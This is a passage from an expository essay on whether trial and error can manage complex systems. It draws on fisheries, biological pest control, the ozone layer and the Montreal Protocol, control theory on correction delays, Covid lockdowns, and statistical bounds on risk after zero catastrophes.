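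Fish stocks can also recover on average while many remain below their targets. In *Recovery of assessed global fish stocks remains uncertain*, Britten, Duarte and Worm (2021) analysed data on assessed stocks in ten reasonable ways, for example by counting every stock equally or by giving large stocks more weight. Six of the ten analyses showed that stocks had recovered on average. Up to 48% of individual stocks were still below their targets.

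The two standard measurements, catch and spawning stock, also do not cover everything that fishing can change. *Over a century of global decline in the growth performance of marine fishes* reports that a combined measure of growth and body size has fallen by about 9% since 1908 in species from managed fisheries, with no clear change in other species. Governments tend to manage the species that fleets catch most heavily, so this does not mean that management stunts fish. But a manager who checks only the two standard measurements could miss the decline.

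### How rarely managers ran the experiment

Since the 1970s, ecologists have promoted a more deliberate form of trial and error called adaptive management. Managers treat a policy as an experiment. For example, they might allow fishing on some reefs, ban it on others, and compare the results. They start with a computer model of the ecosystem, mainly to find out which gaps in their knowledge matter most.

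Carl Walters, a fisheries scientist at the University of British Columbia, helped develop adaptive management. In *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems*, Walters (1997) reviewed 25 planning exercises over 20 years. Only seven led to large experiments, and only two of those had adequate controls and replication. Most of the others either disappeared or turned into endless work on the model. Ten years later, in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, Walters (2007) counted about a hundred attempts, most of which had not included an experiment.

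Monitoring on that scale is expensive, and officials dislike admitting that they do not know which policy is best. Walters also found researchers and managers protecting their existing programmes. Even a legal duty to learn may not help. California law required an adaptive approach to the state's marine reserves, but in *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*, Walters saw little commitment to the monitoring that would show which reserves were working.

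Managers also prefer small pilots, which can miss effects that appear only at full scale. Walters and Ray Hilborn proposed reducing fishing for sockeye salmon throughout Canada's Fraser River to see whether the fish would return to abandoned spawning grounds. Government biologists offered to test the idea at one or a few sites instead. Walters and Hilborn objected that salmon might spread to empty streams only when numbers were high across the whole river, so a pilot could fail even if the idea was right.

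So "careful trial and error" is too generous a description of how society usually manages ecosystems. Governments have tried many policies, but have seldom set them up so that anyone could tell whether a policy had failed.

### Species introduced to control pests

Releasing a foreign species to attack a pest is an experiment that may be impossible to stop. The method has sometimes worked very well. By the 1920s, prickly pear cactus had overrun more than 20 million hectares of eastern Australia. In 1926 scientists began releasing *Cactoblastis*, an Argentine moth whose caterpillars eat the cactus, and within about seven years they had destroyed most of it.

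Matthew Cock and colleagues counted about 6,200 releases of insects to control insect pests up to 2010. About a third produced a lasting population, and only about a tenth controlled the pest satisfactorily. Most of the failed releases did little harm because the introduced insects died out.

Serious harm seems to be rare when the species released eats only a narrow range of plants. David Suckling and René Sforza reviewed 512 species released against weeds and found no known significant harm to other plants from more than 99% of them, though nobody checked after many early releases. Today scientists first offer a candidate insect a range of related plants in quarantine. They need to know what else it will eat, but not why it prefers one plant.

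Predators that eat almost anything have done far more damage. In 1977 officials released the rosy wolf snail on Moorea, in French Polynesia, to control giant African snails that were eating crops. The wolf snail ate the island's native tree snails instead, and nearly all of them were gone from the wild within about ten years. Several species survived only because biologists had taken some of the snails into captivity.

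Even a species with a narrow diet can cause harm if it reaches a place where its food is not a pest. In 1957 *Cactoblastis* was so well regarded that officials released it on the Caribbean island of Nevis. By 1989 it had reached Florida, where it attacks native cacti, and nobody has been able to remove it.

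## The ozone layer and CFCs

For decades people damaged the ozone layer with chemicals that almost everyone considered harmless. Because there is only one ozone layer, scientists could not compare it with an undamaged one, as they can compare a collapsed cod stock with other stocks.

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of the usual two. Most of it is in the stratosphere, about 10 to 50 kilometres up, where it absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts.

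### A chemical chosen for its safety

Refrigerators in the 1920s ran on ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon, solved that problem. In 1930 the chemist Thomas Midgley inhaled one in front of an audience and blew out a candle with it, to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable. Manufacturers later also used CFCs in spray cans, foam and cleaning solvents.

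Midgley's demonstration was a fair test of whether a leak would poison a family or start a kitchen fire, but it didn't show what the gas would do in the atmosphere. In 1973 James Lovelock and colleagues reported that nearly all of the two main CFCs produced up to then was still in the air. They thought this made the compounds useful for tracing the movement of air, and *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants* quotes their statement that the compounds posed "no conceivable hazard".

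Human damage to the ozone layer had already begun. *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* calculates that instruments as good as today's satellites could have detected it by the late 1950s, in the upper stratosphere over the tropics. The main cause then was carbon tetrachloride, a solvent that was in use before CFCs and, like them, releases chlorine.

### How chlorine destroys ozone

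Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, wanted to know what eventually happens to CFCs in the atmosphere. In his Nobel lecture, Rowland listed three processes that usually remove gases from the lower atmosphere. Visible light breaks up coloured gases, rain washes out those that dissolve easily, and almost any compound with carbon-hydrogen bonds reacts with other chemicals in the air. CFCs are colourless, barely dissolve in water and contain no hydrogen, so they stay in the air for decades.

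In June 1974 Molina and Rowland published their theory of what happens next:

1. Winds slowly carry CFCs into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms.
2. A chlorine atom reacts with ozone to form chlorine monoxide and ordinary oxygen: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
3. The chlorine monoxide reacts with a loose oxygen atom, which frees the chlorine: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.
4. The chlorine atom can now react with another ozone molecule.

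One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a more stable compound. This is why CFCs could do serious harm even though they made up less than a billionth of the air.

### A decade of dispute

Molina and Rowland had explained how CFCs could destroy ozone but had not measured any loss. Ozone levels vary with the season, the weather and the sunspot cycle, which made a small decline hard to detect. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they were harmful, but maintained that no such evidence existed. The United States nevertheless banned most CFC spray cans in 1978.

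The theory then began to look less alarming. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued CFC production would eventually destroy about 16% of the world's ozone. As laboratories remeasured the reaction rates, the estimate fell to 5 to 7% in 1982 and 2 to 4% in 1984. Public interest faded, and manufacturers kept finding new uses for CFCs. A sensible reader of the 1984 report could have concluded that the scare was over.

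### The hole over Antarctica

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone above their station at Halley Bay fell sharply every spring. October readings had dropped from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to about 200 in 1984. If brought down to ground level, the ozone overhead would have formed a layer about three millimetres thick in the 1960s and about two millimetres thick in 1984.

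A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but the software flagged readings below 180 units as probable errors, and scientists were still checking them when the British team published. The British team had the advantage of measurements from the same place going back to the 1950s.

Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, called the ozone hole "a total surprise". In *Emission to kill*, Crutzen (2001) wrote that nobody had expected the greatest ozone loss to be so far from where people release CFCs, and that scientists had greatly underestimated how severe the problem was.

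The models had left out stratospheric clouds. In the Antarctic winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps air so cold that clouds form in the stratosphere. On the surface of the cloud particles, stable chlorine compounds turn back into forms that sunlight can split, so large amounts of chlorine become active when the sun returns in spring. Free oxygen atoms are scarce at that height, and much of the ozone destruction depends instead on reactions between pairs of chlorine monoxide molecules. The rate of that reaction grows with the square of the chlorine monoxide concentration, so doubling the concentration quadruples the rate.

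Susan Solomon, an American atmospheric chemist, and colleagues proposed in 1986 that the clouds played a role in the ozone loss. Other researchers blamed the sunspot cycle or a change in the winds. In August and September 1987, a research plane flew from Chile into the vortex and measured low ozone where chlorine monoxide was high, which largely settled the dispute over the cause.

### The Montreal Protocol

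Without waiting for that result, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while the plane was still making its flights. The treaty required richer countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

A 50% cut was too small because CFCs leave the air slowly. In the late 1980s the atmosphere held roughly 9 million tonnes of CFC-12, the most common type, and lost about 1% of that, or 90,000 tonnes, each year. The world was releasing more than 400,000 tonnes a year. Halving that would still have added CFC-12 more than twice as fast as it disappeared. Keeping the amount in the air steady would have taken a cut of nearly 80%.

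The treaty allowed governments to revise it as evidence came in. In London in 1990, they agreed to end CFC production in richer countries by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. In Copenhagen in 1992, they moved the deadline for richer countries up from 2000 to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010. Scientists projected that ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine would decline only under the Copenhagen terms.

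By November 2026 countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat.

### The world without a treaty

Atmospheric chemists have no equivalent of the placebo group in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, so they have to use models to estimate what would have happened without the treaty. NASA Earth Observatory describes a model in which use of ozone-depleting substances keeps growing and 67% of the ozone is gone by 2065. The loss cools the stratosphere and strengthens its circulation until the clouds now confined to the poles form over the tropics, where ozone then collapses.

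The simulation is a poor forecast of what people would have done, because it assumes that CFC use grows by 3% a year for decades while the ozone layer visibly deteriorates. Somebody would surely have intervened before 2065. The simulation is better evidence of how much damage unchecked CFC use could have done to the atmosphere.

In *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues (2015) simulated past years with their actual weather, changing only the levels of ozone-depleting chemicals. They found that without the treaty, the Antarctic ozone hole would have been about 40% larger by 2013, and the unusually cold Arctic winter of 2011 would have produced a deep hole there too, much closer to where people live.

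Both results depend on the chemistry being right. Somebody who knew only the history of ozone measurements could not have calculated either.

### A slow recovery

The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives the recovery dates from the 2022 ozone assessment, which the organization sponsored with the UN Environment Programme. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full version of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

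The size of the ozone hole is an unreliable measure of progress from one year to the next. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest by area in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US agency that tracks the hole with NASA, attributes this to an unusually strong polar vortex. The 2026 hole would have been about 10 to 20% larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels. An observer who did not know the chemistry might reasonably have concluded from the 2026 hole that the treaty had stopped working.

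Recovery could also take longer than planned. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use as raw materials, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would leak and that production would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that both assumptions were wrong. This use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and if current practices continue, recovery at middle latitudes would come about seven years later than if leaks were held to 0.5%, according to a summary of the study in the trade publication Refindustry.

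Some producers have broken the rules. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. Emissions can be traced this way only where there are stations. In September 2026 the WMO warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery is disappearing (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026). Two months later the treaty's members failed to agree on how to add stations in poorly covered regions.

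### What saved the ozone layer

Molina and Rowland's theory came eleven years before the discovery of the ozone hole, so scientists had already begun measuring the relevant reactions and building instruments to detect chlorine monoxide. The theory itself benefited from earlier work. ESA's *Paul J. Crutzen* recounts that Crutzen had already studied how exhaust from planned fleets of supersonic airliners might harm ozone, and that he modelled the effect of CFCs as soon as he received a draft of the 1974 paper.

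Industry could also find replacements. Other propellants worked in most spray cans, and electronics firms found they could clean circuit boards with water-based products or avoid the need to clean them. Refrigeration was harder, and manufacturers moved first to compounds that damaged ozone less and then to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine. HFCs are strong greenhouse gases, so in 2016 the treaty's members agreed to cut them too.

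It helped that relatively few companies made CFCs, because governments could regulate factories instead of hundreds of millions of refrigerators. DuPont, which produced about a quarter of the world's supply, opposed strict controls for years. It announced in March 1988 that it would stop production, days after a NASA-led panel reported that ozone was falling over populated regions too. By then DuPont could expect to sell the replacements, whereas Canada's fisheries minister had no substitute jobs to offer the people of Newfoundland's coastal towns.

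Luck also mattered. The most severe loss happened over a continent with almost no inhabitants, so the world got a conspicuous warning with little immediate harm. Industry had also built its products around chlorine rather than bromine. Mother Jones' *Our Lucky Ozone Escape* (2010) reports that Crutzen put bromine at 45 times as effective as chlorine at destroying ozone. In a Nobel lecture, Crutzen said that if companies had developed bromine compounds instead, there would have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause.

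Mother Jones exaggerates when it calls DuPont's choice of chlorine over bromine a chance decision between two elements that seemed interchangeable. Bromine costs more, and the direct bromine counterpart of CFC-12 breaks down within about three years, so less of it would reach the stratosphere. But some bromine compounds last much longer, such as the fire suppressant Halon 1301, which stays in the air for about 70 years. Nobody in 1930 chose chlorine to protect the ozone layer, and choosing bromine could have done far more damage before 1974.

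### Acting on partial understanding

*How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025), from the environmental policy institute IGSD, calls the treaty proof that people can organise to protect a global commons. Defenders of the argument from past success can add that governments signed it when the standard models had failed to predict the ozone hole and scientists had not yet established why it formed. On this view, governments addressed a global problem by trial and error, beginning with a cut that was too small and correcting it twice within five years.

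But the governments knew what to correct only because chemists had explained how CFCs destroy ozone. In Brunnermeier's terms, the chemists understood enough to say whether more CFCs would mean less ozone, though not where the loss would be worst or how fast it would come. The hole over Antarctica did not by itself show that CFCs released elsewhere were the cause, and if the sunspot explanation had been right, banning CFCs would have been pointless. The case is therefore good evidence that society can act on partial understanding, but weak evidence that it can manage a complex system without any.

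Waiting until people were harmed before limiting CFCs would have worked badly. Skin cancer often appears decades after the sun exposure that contributes to it, and doctors would have had to separate the effect of thinner ozone from the effect of more beach holidays. Even if governments had then ended all emissions, about 60% of the CFC-12 in the air would still have been there 50 years later.

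## The conditions under which trial and error worked

An anaesthetist can work by watching for trouble because it shows at once and she can usually correct it. CFCs met neither condition, so waiting for people to get hurt would have been a bad way to manage them.

The table compares eleven episodes from the five histories on these points. "Stable" means the system did not change in response to attempts to manage it.

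| Episode | Size of trial | Error signal | Correction delay | Pace of harm | Reversible? | System |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthetic overdose | One patient | Breathing and circulation, at once | Minutes | Minutes | Usually, if caught in time | Stable |
| Thalidomide | 46 countries | Rare birth defects, months later | About 4 years | Rose with sales | Sales yes, injuries no | Stable |
| Flecainide | National market | Hidden among ordinary heart deaths | About 4 years | Rose with prescriptions | Prescriptions yes, deaths no | Stable |
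| Vioxx | Over 80 million people | Extra cases of a common illness | About 5 years | Rose with use | Sales yes, injuries no | Stable |
| Antibiotic resistance | One patient, then others | Laboratory tests, where they exist | Often years | Days in a patient, years in a country | Sometimes | Adaptive |
| US inflation, 1965–83 | Whole economy | Published prices | Over 10 years | Years | Yes, at a high cost in jobs | Adaptive, partly strategic |
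| Panic of 2008 | Financial system | Unclear until lenders fled | Years to notice, weeks to respond | Days | Mostly, by 2014 | Strategic |
| Flash Crash | Linked share markets | Prices, at once | Seconds, by automatic pause | Seconds | Mostly | Strategic |
| Knight Capital | One firm | Unread emails, then huge holdings | 45 minutes | About $10 million a minute | Not for the firm | Stable |
| Northern cod | Whole stock | Uncertain surveys | About 6 years | Slow, then sudden | Not within a working life | Fish stable, crews adaptive |
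| CFCs | Whole planet | Theory, then the ozone hole | Over 20 years | Decades | By about 2066 | Chemistry stable, some producers strategic |

Eleven hand-picked episodes cannot show how much each condition matters, but one counterexample is enough to show that a condition is unnecessary or insufficient by itself.

Knowing the mechanism is neither necessary nor sufficient for managing a system. Anaesthetists do well without that knowledge, while Knight's engineers could read every line of their code and still made the losses worse. Slow harm does not guarantee success either, since the cod declined over years and managers still failed to protect it. Very fast harm can be manageable if the response is equally fast, as when the Chicago exchange paused trading for five seconds.

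A clear signal helps little unless someone with authority acts on it. After the 1989 warning about cod, for example, Canada's fisheries minister cut the catch limit only slightly. Systems that adapt to interventions are harder to manage, but management can still work. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, yet the drugs still save far more people than resistance kills.

Small trials limit the damage and leave an untreated group for comparison. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, with fewer than 1,500 patients, revealed a danger of flecainide that four years of sales had not. Nobody could run such a comparison on the ozone layer, so governments had to rely on chemists' theory.

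In the episodes that ended well, people corrected the problem before it destroyed what the system needed to recover. After the 2008 financial crisis, workers still had their skills, and once chlorine declines, sunlight will keep making new ozone. But the cod fleet caught the fish that would have produced the next generation. Many of the people harmed in these episodes never recovered, even when the system did.

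### Why the United States had no catastrophe

In *Averting Catastrophe* (1988), Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse asked why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States. They studied toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, damage to the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect.

They saw four reasons to expect trial and error to fail. Some trials expose a large part of the planet at once. Some effects are irreversible, such as the pollution of groundwater that takes centuries to renew itself. Signs of error can come late, as with the insecticide DDT, where persuasive evidence took about 25 years to accumulate. There are also too many hazards to watch, with more than 60,000 chemicals in commercial use in the United States. This last obstacle barely shows in the table, where each row covers a single hazard, but it resembles the problem of drug combinations,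 which are too numerous to test.

Morone and Woodhouse, who had assumed that American regulators had done a poor job, were surprised by how much people had learned from their mistakes with pesticides. Beekeepers noticed damage to their bees soon after farmers began spraying in the 1870s. Entomologists then enclosed a tree and its bees in netting, sprayed it as usual, and found that a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s, advisers were telling farmers not to spray until the trees had finished blossoming. Much later, farmers replaced DDT and similar chemicals with ones that break down faster. In 1970, residues of the older chemicals in food were uncomfortably close to the accepted limit. By the 1980s, Americans were taking in less than 1% of the limit for malathion, one of the replacements.

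The book identifies five strategies that regulators used, usually incompletely. The fullest example is recombinant DNA research, in which scientists splice genetic material from one organism into another. In the 1970s, many people feared that this research would create new epidemic diseases.

- **Protect against the worst outcome.** The US National Institutes of Health banned six classes of experiment. It required laboratories to contain the others, partly by using organisms that were unlikely to survive outside.
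- **Err on the side of caution.** Researchers had to show that an experiment was safe, and officials did not have to prove it dangerous.
- **Test the danger.** Scientists deliberately ran worst-case experiments under controlled conditions.
- **Set priorities.** They began with the gravest possibilities and with the strain of bacteria that most laboratories used.
- **Learn from experience.** As evidence of safety accumulated, the institutes relaxed the rules in steps, eventually lifting all the bans and most of the containment requirements.

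Nuclear regulators had fewer options. Causing a meltdown on purpose would have been dangerous and would have shown only one of the many ways a meltdown can unfold. After reactors grew larger in the 1960s, engineers could no longer guarantee that the building would contain an accident, so regulators had to rely mainly on preventing one.

Morone and Woodhouse concluded that ordinary trial and error works well if errors are mild enough to bear and understandable feedback comes fairly soon. When a problem doesn't meet these conditions, they recommend changing it so that trial and error becomes possible. Containment makes errors milder, and a controlled pilot can show what caused a result. If feedback is too slow, people can try several approaches at once, as the Manhattan Project did with methods of enriching uranium for the first atomic bombs.

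This advice is useful, but it is based on a record that covers only civilian technology in one country. That record leaves out the 1984 leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed several thousand people, and the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, puts Chernobyl's toll at about 35 deaths soon after the accident and roughly 4,000 projected cancer deaths.

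The American record may also have been worse than it looked. Morone and Woodhouse were concerned with threats that could kill thousands of people a year. The heart drugs of the 1980s may have been killing that many in the United States while they were writing, if the very uncertain estimate of 50,000 deaths a year is even roughly right, though medicines were outside the scope of their study. They also reported that ozone damage might be smaller than scientists had first expected, and they thought international action improbable. The Antarctic ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol proved them wrong on both points.

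They acknowledged that the record looked good partly because of luck and partly because some harms had not yet appeared. Their book is more convincing about how to make trial and error safer than about how well the United States had done it.

### Resilience and the dilemma of control

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, thought regulators were already too cautious. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), his response to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident a few days earlier, he argued that people learn by making mistakes, so a rule against trying anything without a guarantee of safety would stop them from learning. He wrote that the steam engine would never have passed such a test. Because the list of conceivable harms is endless, a society that guards against all of them will use up the resources it needs for the harm it failed to foresee.

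Wildavsky preferred resilience to anticipation. He defined resilience as the capacity to overcome unexpected difficulties after they occur. In an Econlib article, he and the software engineer Adam Wildavsky argue that to anticipate a harm, people must know what will go wrong, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse. To be resilient, they need general reserves such as wealth, knowledge and capable organisations. Canada drew on such reserves after closing its cod fishery in 1992, when it made payments to fishermen and plant workers that supported their families but could not bring back the cod.

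David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, was less confident that society could correct its mistakes later. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling quote his 1980 statement of the problem. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow", because people have built jobs, investments and habits around the technology.

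The CFC industry fits this description well. In 1930 nobody had reason to restrict the new refrigerant, and by 1974 factories around the world depended on it. The cod fishery fits the second half. By 1989 the minister had a usable estimate of the danger, but many coastal towns depended on the fishery.

Both halves of the dilemma can be eased, however. Heart specialists could have learned much earlier that flecainide was dangerous if they had counted deaths before the drug went on sale. Substitutes made it much easier for governments to ban CFCs. Collingridge recommended keeping several technical options open and choosing technologies that still perform acceptably when people have been wrong about them. Genus and Stirling add that many small units leave more options open than a few very large ones.

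Wildavsky wanted variety too. He opposed singling out nuclear power for a ban, but said he would want to limit it if it looked likely to dominate the energy industry. He and Collingridge both doubted that anyone could foresee a technology's effects. But Wildavsky expected society to get better at correcting errors as it grew richer and more experienced, while Collingridge expected each technology to become harder to change as people came to depend on it.

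Both expectations can be right, because a country can grow richer while one of its industries becomes harder to control. How much a particular loss matters depends on whether general wealth can repair it. Wealth can often repair financial losses, but it could do little for the tree snails of Moorea.

Wildavsky accepted that resilience has limits. Wildavsky and Weiner wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978) that if the slightest error could spread through a system and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. In his later book *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky still held that resilience is usually better, but agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. He therefore disagrees with more cautious writers partly about how many hazards warrant prevention.

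*Social Control of Technological Risks* considers how Collingridge's dilemma has held up over four decades. Industrial democracies have controlled many risks better than the dilemma's starkest form would predict, often because a new technology caused harm in a familiar way. A new kind of factory, for example, may emit a pollutant that chemists already understand. Nuclear power and aviation are less predictable, but relatively few organisations run them, those organisations are technically competent, and engineers can build in several layers of protection.

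Risks have been harder to control when they cause harm in new ways, or when the harm depends heavily on how people respond. Even with familiar risks, regulation usually lagged behind the technology and caught up later. The article counts this as success only if nature does not collapse in the meantime. It also cites Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who argue that governments tend to over-exploit resources such as fisheries because political pressure favours optimistic readings of uncertain evidence. Canada's cod quotas after 1989 are a good example.

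### How long a correction can wait

Control theory, the mathematics of keeping systems on course, gives an exact limit on delay in one simple case. Suppose that something has moved away from where a manager wants it, and that this deviation grows at rate *a* if nobody intervenes. The manager pushes back in proportion to the size of the deviation as observed a time *T* earlier:

d*y*/d*t* = *ay*(*t*) − *ky*(*t* − *T*).

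Here *y* is the deviation and *k* is the strength of the correction. With no delay, any *k* greater than *a* makes the deviation shrink towards zero. With a delay, as Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025) explain in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, it shrinks only if

*T* < arccos(*a*/*k*) / √(*k*² − *a*²).

For a deviation that doubles every year, the limits are as follows.

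| Strength of correction, *k* | The delay must be shorter than |
|---|---|
| 1.1 × *a* | 16.2 months |
| 1.5 × *a* | 13.0 months |
| 2 × *a* | 10.5 months |
| 3 × *a* | 7.5 months |

A manager who pushes harder to keep up can tolerate less delay. A strong correction based on old information continues after the deviation has gone and creates a new one in the opposite direction. The swings then get larger, as they do when a bather keeps turning the shower handle. A gentler correction avoids this, but one that is too gentle cannot stop the deviation from growing.

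As *k* falls towards *a*, the limit on the delay *T* rises towards 1/*a* but never reaches it, so this kind of correction can work only if *aT* is less than 1. Since the doubling time is about 0.69/*a*, the delay must be under about 1.44 doubling times. That is about 17 months for a deviation that doubles every year, and about six weeks for one that doubles every month.

*Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) gives the example of a controller that works well until the equipment that carries out its instructions slows down. The controller then amplifies the disturbance it is meant to remove.

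The 1.44 limit applies only to steady exponential growth and to corrections that respond only to the size of the deviation, so it does not give a deadline for the cod or CFCs, which followed different equations. A manager who also responds to how fast the deviation is changing can tolerate a longer delay. In practice, the safe delay is often much shorter, because nobody knows exactly how strong a correction will be.

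Covid-19 shows how much shorter than the doubling time the delay must be. Casella (2020), in *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled on the basis of daily test reports?*, fitted a simple model to early outbreaks in China, Italy, France and Britain. Before full lockdown, cases doubled every 4.3 to 5.8 days, and a new restriction took 9 to 12 days to affect the reports. This delay of 1.7 to 2.8 doubling times was already over the limit, before adding the two to four days that governments needed to decide and act. Casella calculated that the whole delay should be less than about a quarter of the doubling time to leave a reasonable margin for uncertainty. For harm that doubles yearly, that would be under three months. *Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic* (2022) uses a different model and also finds that control becomes unstable when feedback takes too long compared with the time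 people remain infectious.

Governments could still stop the outbreaks with a lockdown strict enough to make infections decline. The delay rule doesn't apply to such a lockdown because it ends the growth at once, so nobody has to keep adjusting to old reports. But because of the delay, reported cases keep rising after the lockdown begins. In Italy, reported active cases peaked at about eight times their number when the lockdown began, and in France at about ten times, so a government that waits until its hospitals are nearly full has waited far too long.

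### How understanding buys time

With an accurate model, a manager can tolerate longer delays by working out what has happened since the last observation. Suppose the latest reliable figure, from three years ago, showed a deviation of 10 units. If the deviation doubles yearly and nobody has intervened, it is now 80. A manager who knows the growth rate can calculate this and avoid a response sized for 10 units, which would be far too small. If anyone has made corrections since the observation, the manager includes their calculated effects.

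Kunisch and Rodrigues prove that, in their class of systems, a manager can overcome the delay by predicting what the deviation will be when the next correction takes effect and basing the correction on that prediction. Nothing can help until the first correction takes effect. After that, the system behaves as if there were no delay, provided the model and the observations are exact.

Real observations are never exact, and growth magnifies their errors. In the example, an error of one unit in the old figure becomes an error of eight units in the prediction. Kunisch and Rodrigues show that errors in estimating the state can leave a deviation that never disappears, with an upper limit proportional to those errors. Errors in the growth rate also matter more as the delay gets longer. Underestimating the rate by 10% makes the predicted deviation 19% too small after three years and 50% too small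 after ten.

The manager must also keep observing. Kunisch and Rodrigues consider a plan that is calculated once at the start and then carried out without checking. It works perfectly in theory, but in practice a small initial error can keep growing because nothing in the plan responds to it.

To gain time, a manager needs to know how fast a deviation grows and how a correction will affect it, but not every underlying cause. The ozone chemists knew enough to do this, even though their models missed the Antarctic hole. Canada's fishery managers also had a model, but it could not have given them more time because they started from an inflated estimate of the cod stock.

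A model can also become wrong because people act on it, as American officials discovered with the Phillips curve. But some models of adaptive systems remain reliable. Natural selection still explained how bacteria became resistant to streptomycin, so doctors who understood it could add a second drug before resistance took over.

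## How much a record without catastrophe can prove

People have invented thousands of technologies, and none has wiped out humanity. This is evidence that new technologies are rarely that dangerous, but it is weaker than it looks because few of those technologies could have wiped out humanity.

### What zero disasters rule out

The rule of three applies to disasters as well as to drug injuries. After *n* independent cases without such an event, the 95% upper bound on the risk per case is about 3/*n*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure, and stated it for samples of more than 30 cases. The exact bound, for any number of cases, is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

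Suppose 20 frightening technologies have arrived and none has caused a catastrophe. The exact 95% upper bound on the risk from each is about 14%. If each had carried that risk, there would still have been a 5% chance of none of the 20 causing a catastrophe. If the next five carried the same risk, at least one catastrophe among them would be slightly more likely than not.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that 3/*n*, being an upper bound, is a pessimistic estimate of the risk, and that the pessimism compounds when people combine several such figures. To get a best guess, a Bayesian statistician would start with a prior, a spread of beliefs about the risk before seeing any cases, and then update it. One common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives an average estimate of 1/(2*n* + 2) after *n* clean cases.

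| Cases without a disaster | Upper bound on risk per case | Estimate from the Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 8.3% |
| 10 | 26% | 4.5% |
| 20 | 14% | 2.4% |
| 100 | 3% | 0.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.2% |

A 2.4% risk is small for most purposes, but it would be enormous if the outcome were the end of humanity. Twenty cases without a catastrophe cannot justify a lower estimate without other evidence.

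### Why technologies are not like coin tosses

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, points out that the bound assumes the cases are independent and equally risky. Past technologies are not independent of one another, and their risks differ.

The 20 technologies are not independent cases, because many of them relied on the same regulators, engineering habits and long stretches of peace. If they fall into five groups, and everything in a group succeeds or fails together, the record contains only five independent cases, and the bound rises from 14% to 45%.

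The cases also differ in how much risk they carry. A list of 20 inventions might include 18, such as the bicycle, that could never have caused a global catastrophe. Only the other two are evidence about dangerous inventions, and two cases without a catastrophe give a 95% upper bound of 78% on the risk per invention. Differences between cases can also make the record look too pessimistic. For example, counting early plane crashes would overstate the risk of flying today.

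If we count only disasters, we also treat a near miss the same as a case that was never dangerous. The ozone layer survived, but according to Crutzen it might not have if industry had based its products on bromine.

The risk of nuclear war is ongoing and recurs every year. Dynomight (2024), in *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, starts from a guess that a crisis as severe as the Cuban one of 1962 has a 4% chance of happening each year and a 25% chance of leading to nuclear war, which makes the risk of war 1% a year. At that rate, the chance of 62 years without a nuclear war is about 54%, so it is hardly surprising that none has happened.

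How far to lower the 1% estimate depends on how sure someone was of it. Someone who thought the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 5% should now say about 0.64%, while someone nearly certain of 1% should say 0.986%. Dynomight thinks the wider range is more reasonable, and that the clean record therefore counts, but only a little.

### Failures that leave no record

Survivorship bias comes from treating the survivors of a process as typical of everyone who went through it. Investment funds that do badly tend to close and drop out of the databases. *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* (2026) cites estimates that studies of the remaining funds overstate returns by 1 to 2 percentage points a year. Over 20 years, an error of 1.4 points a year would make an investment look about 30% more profitable than it was.

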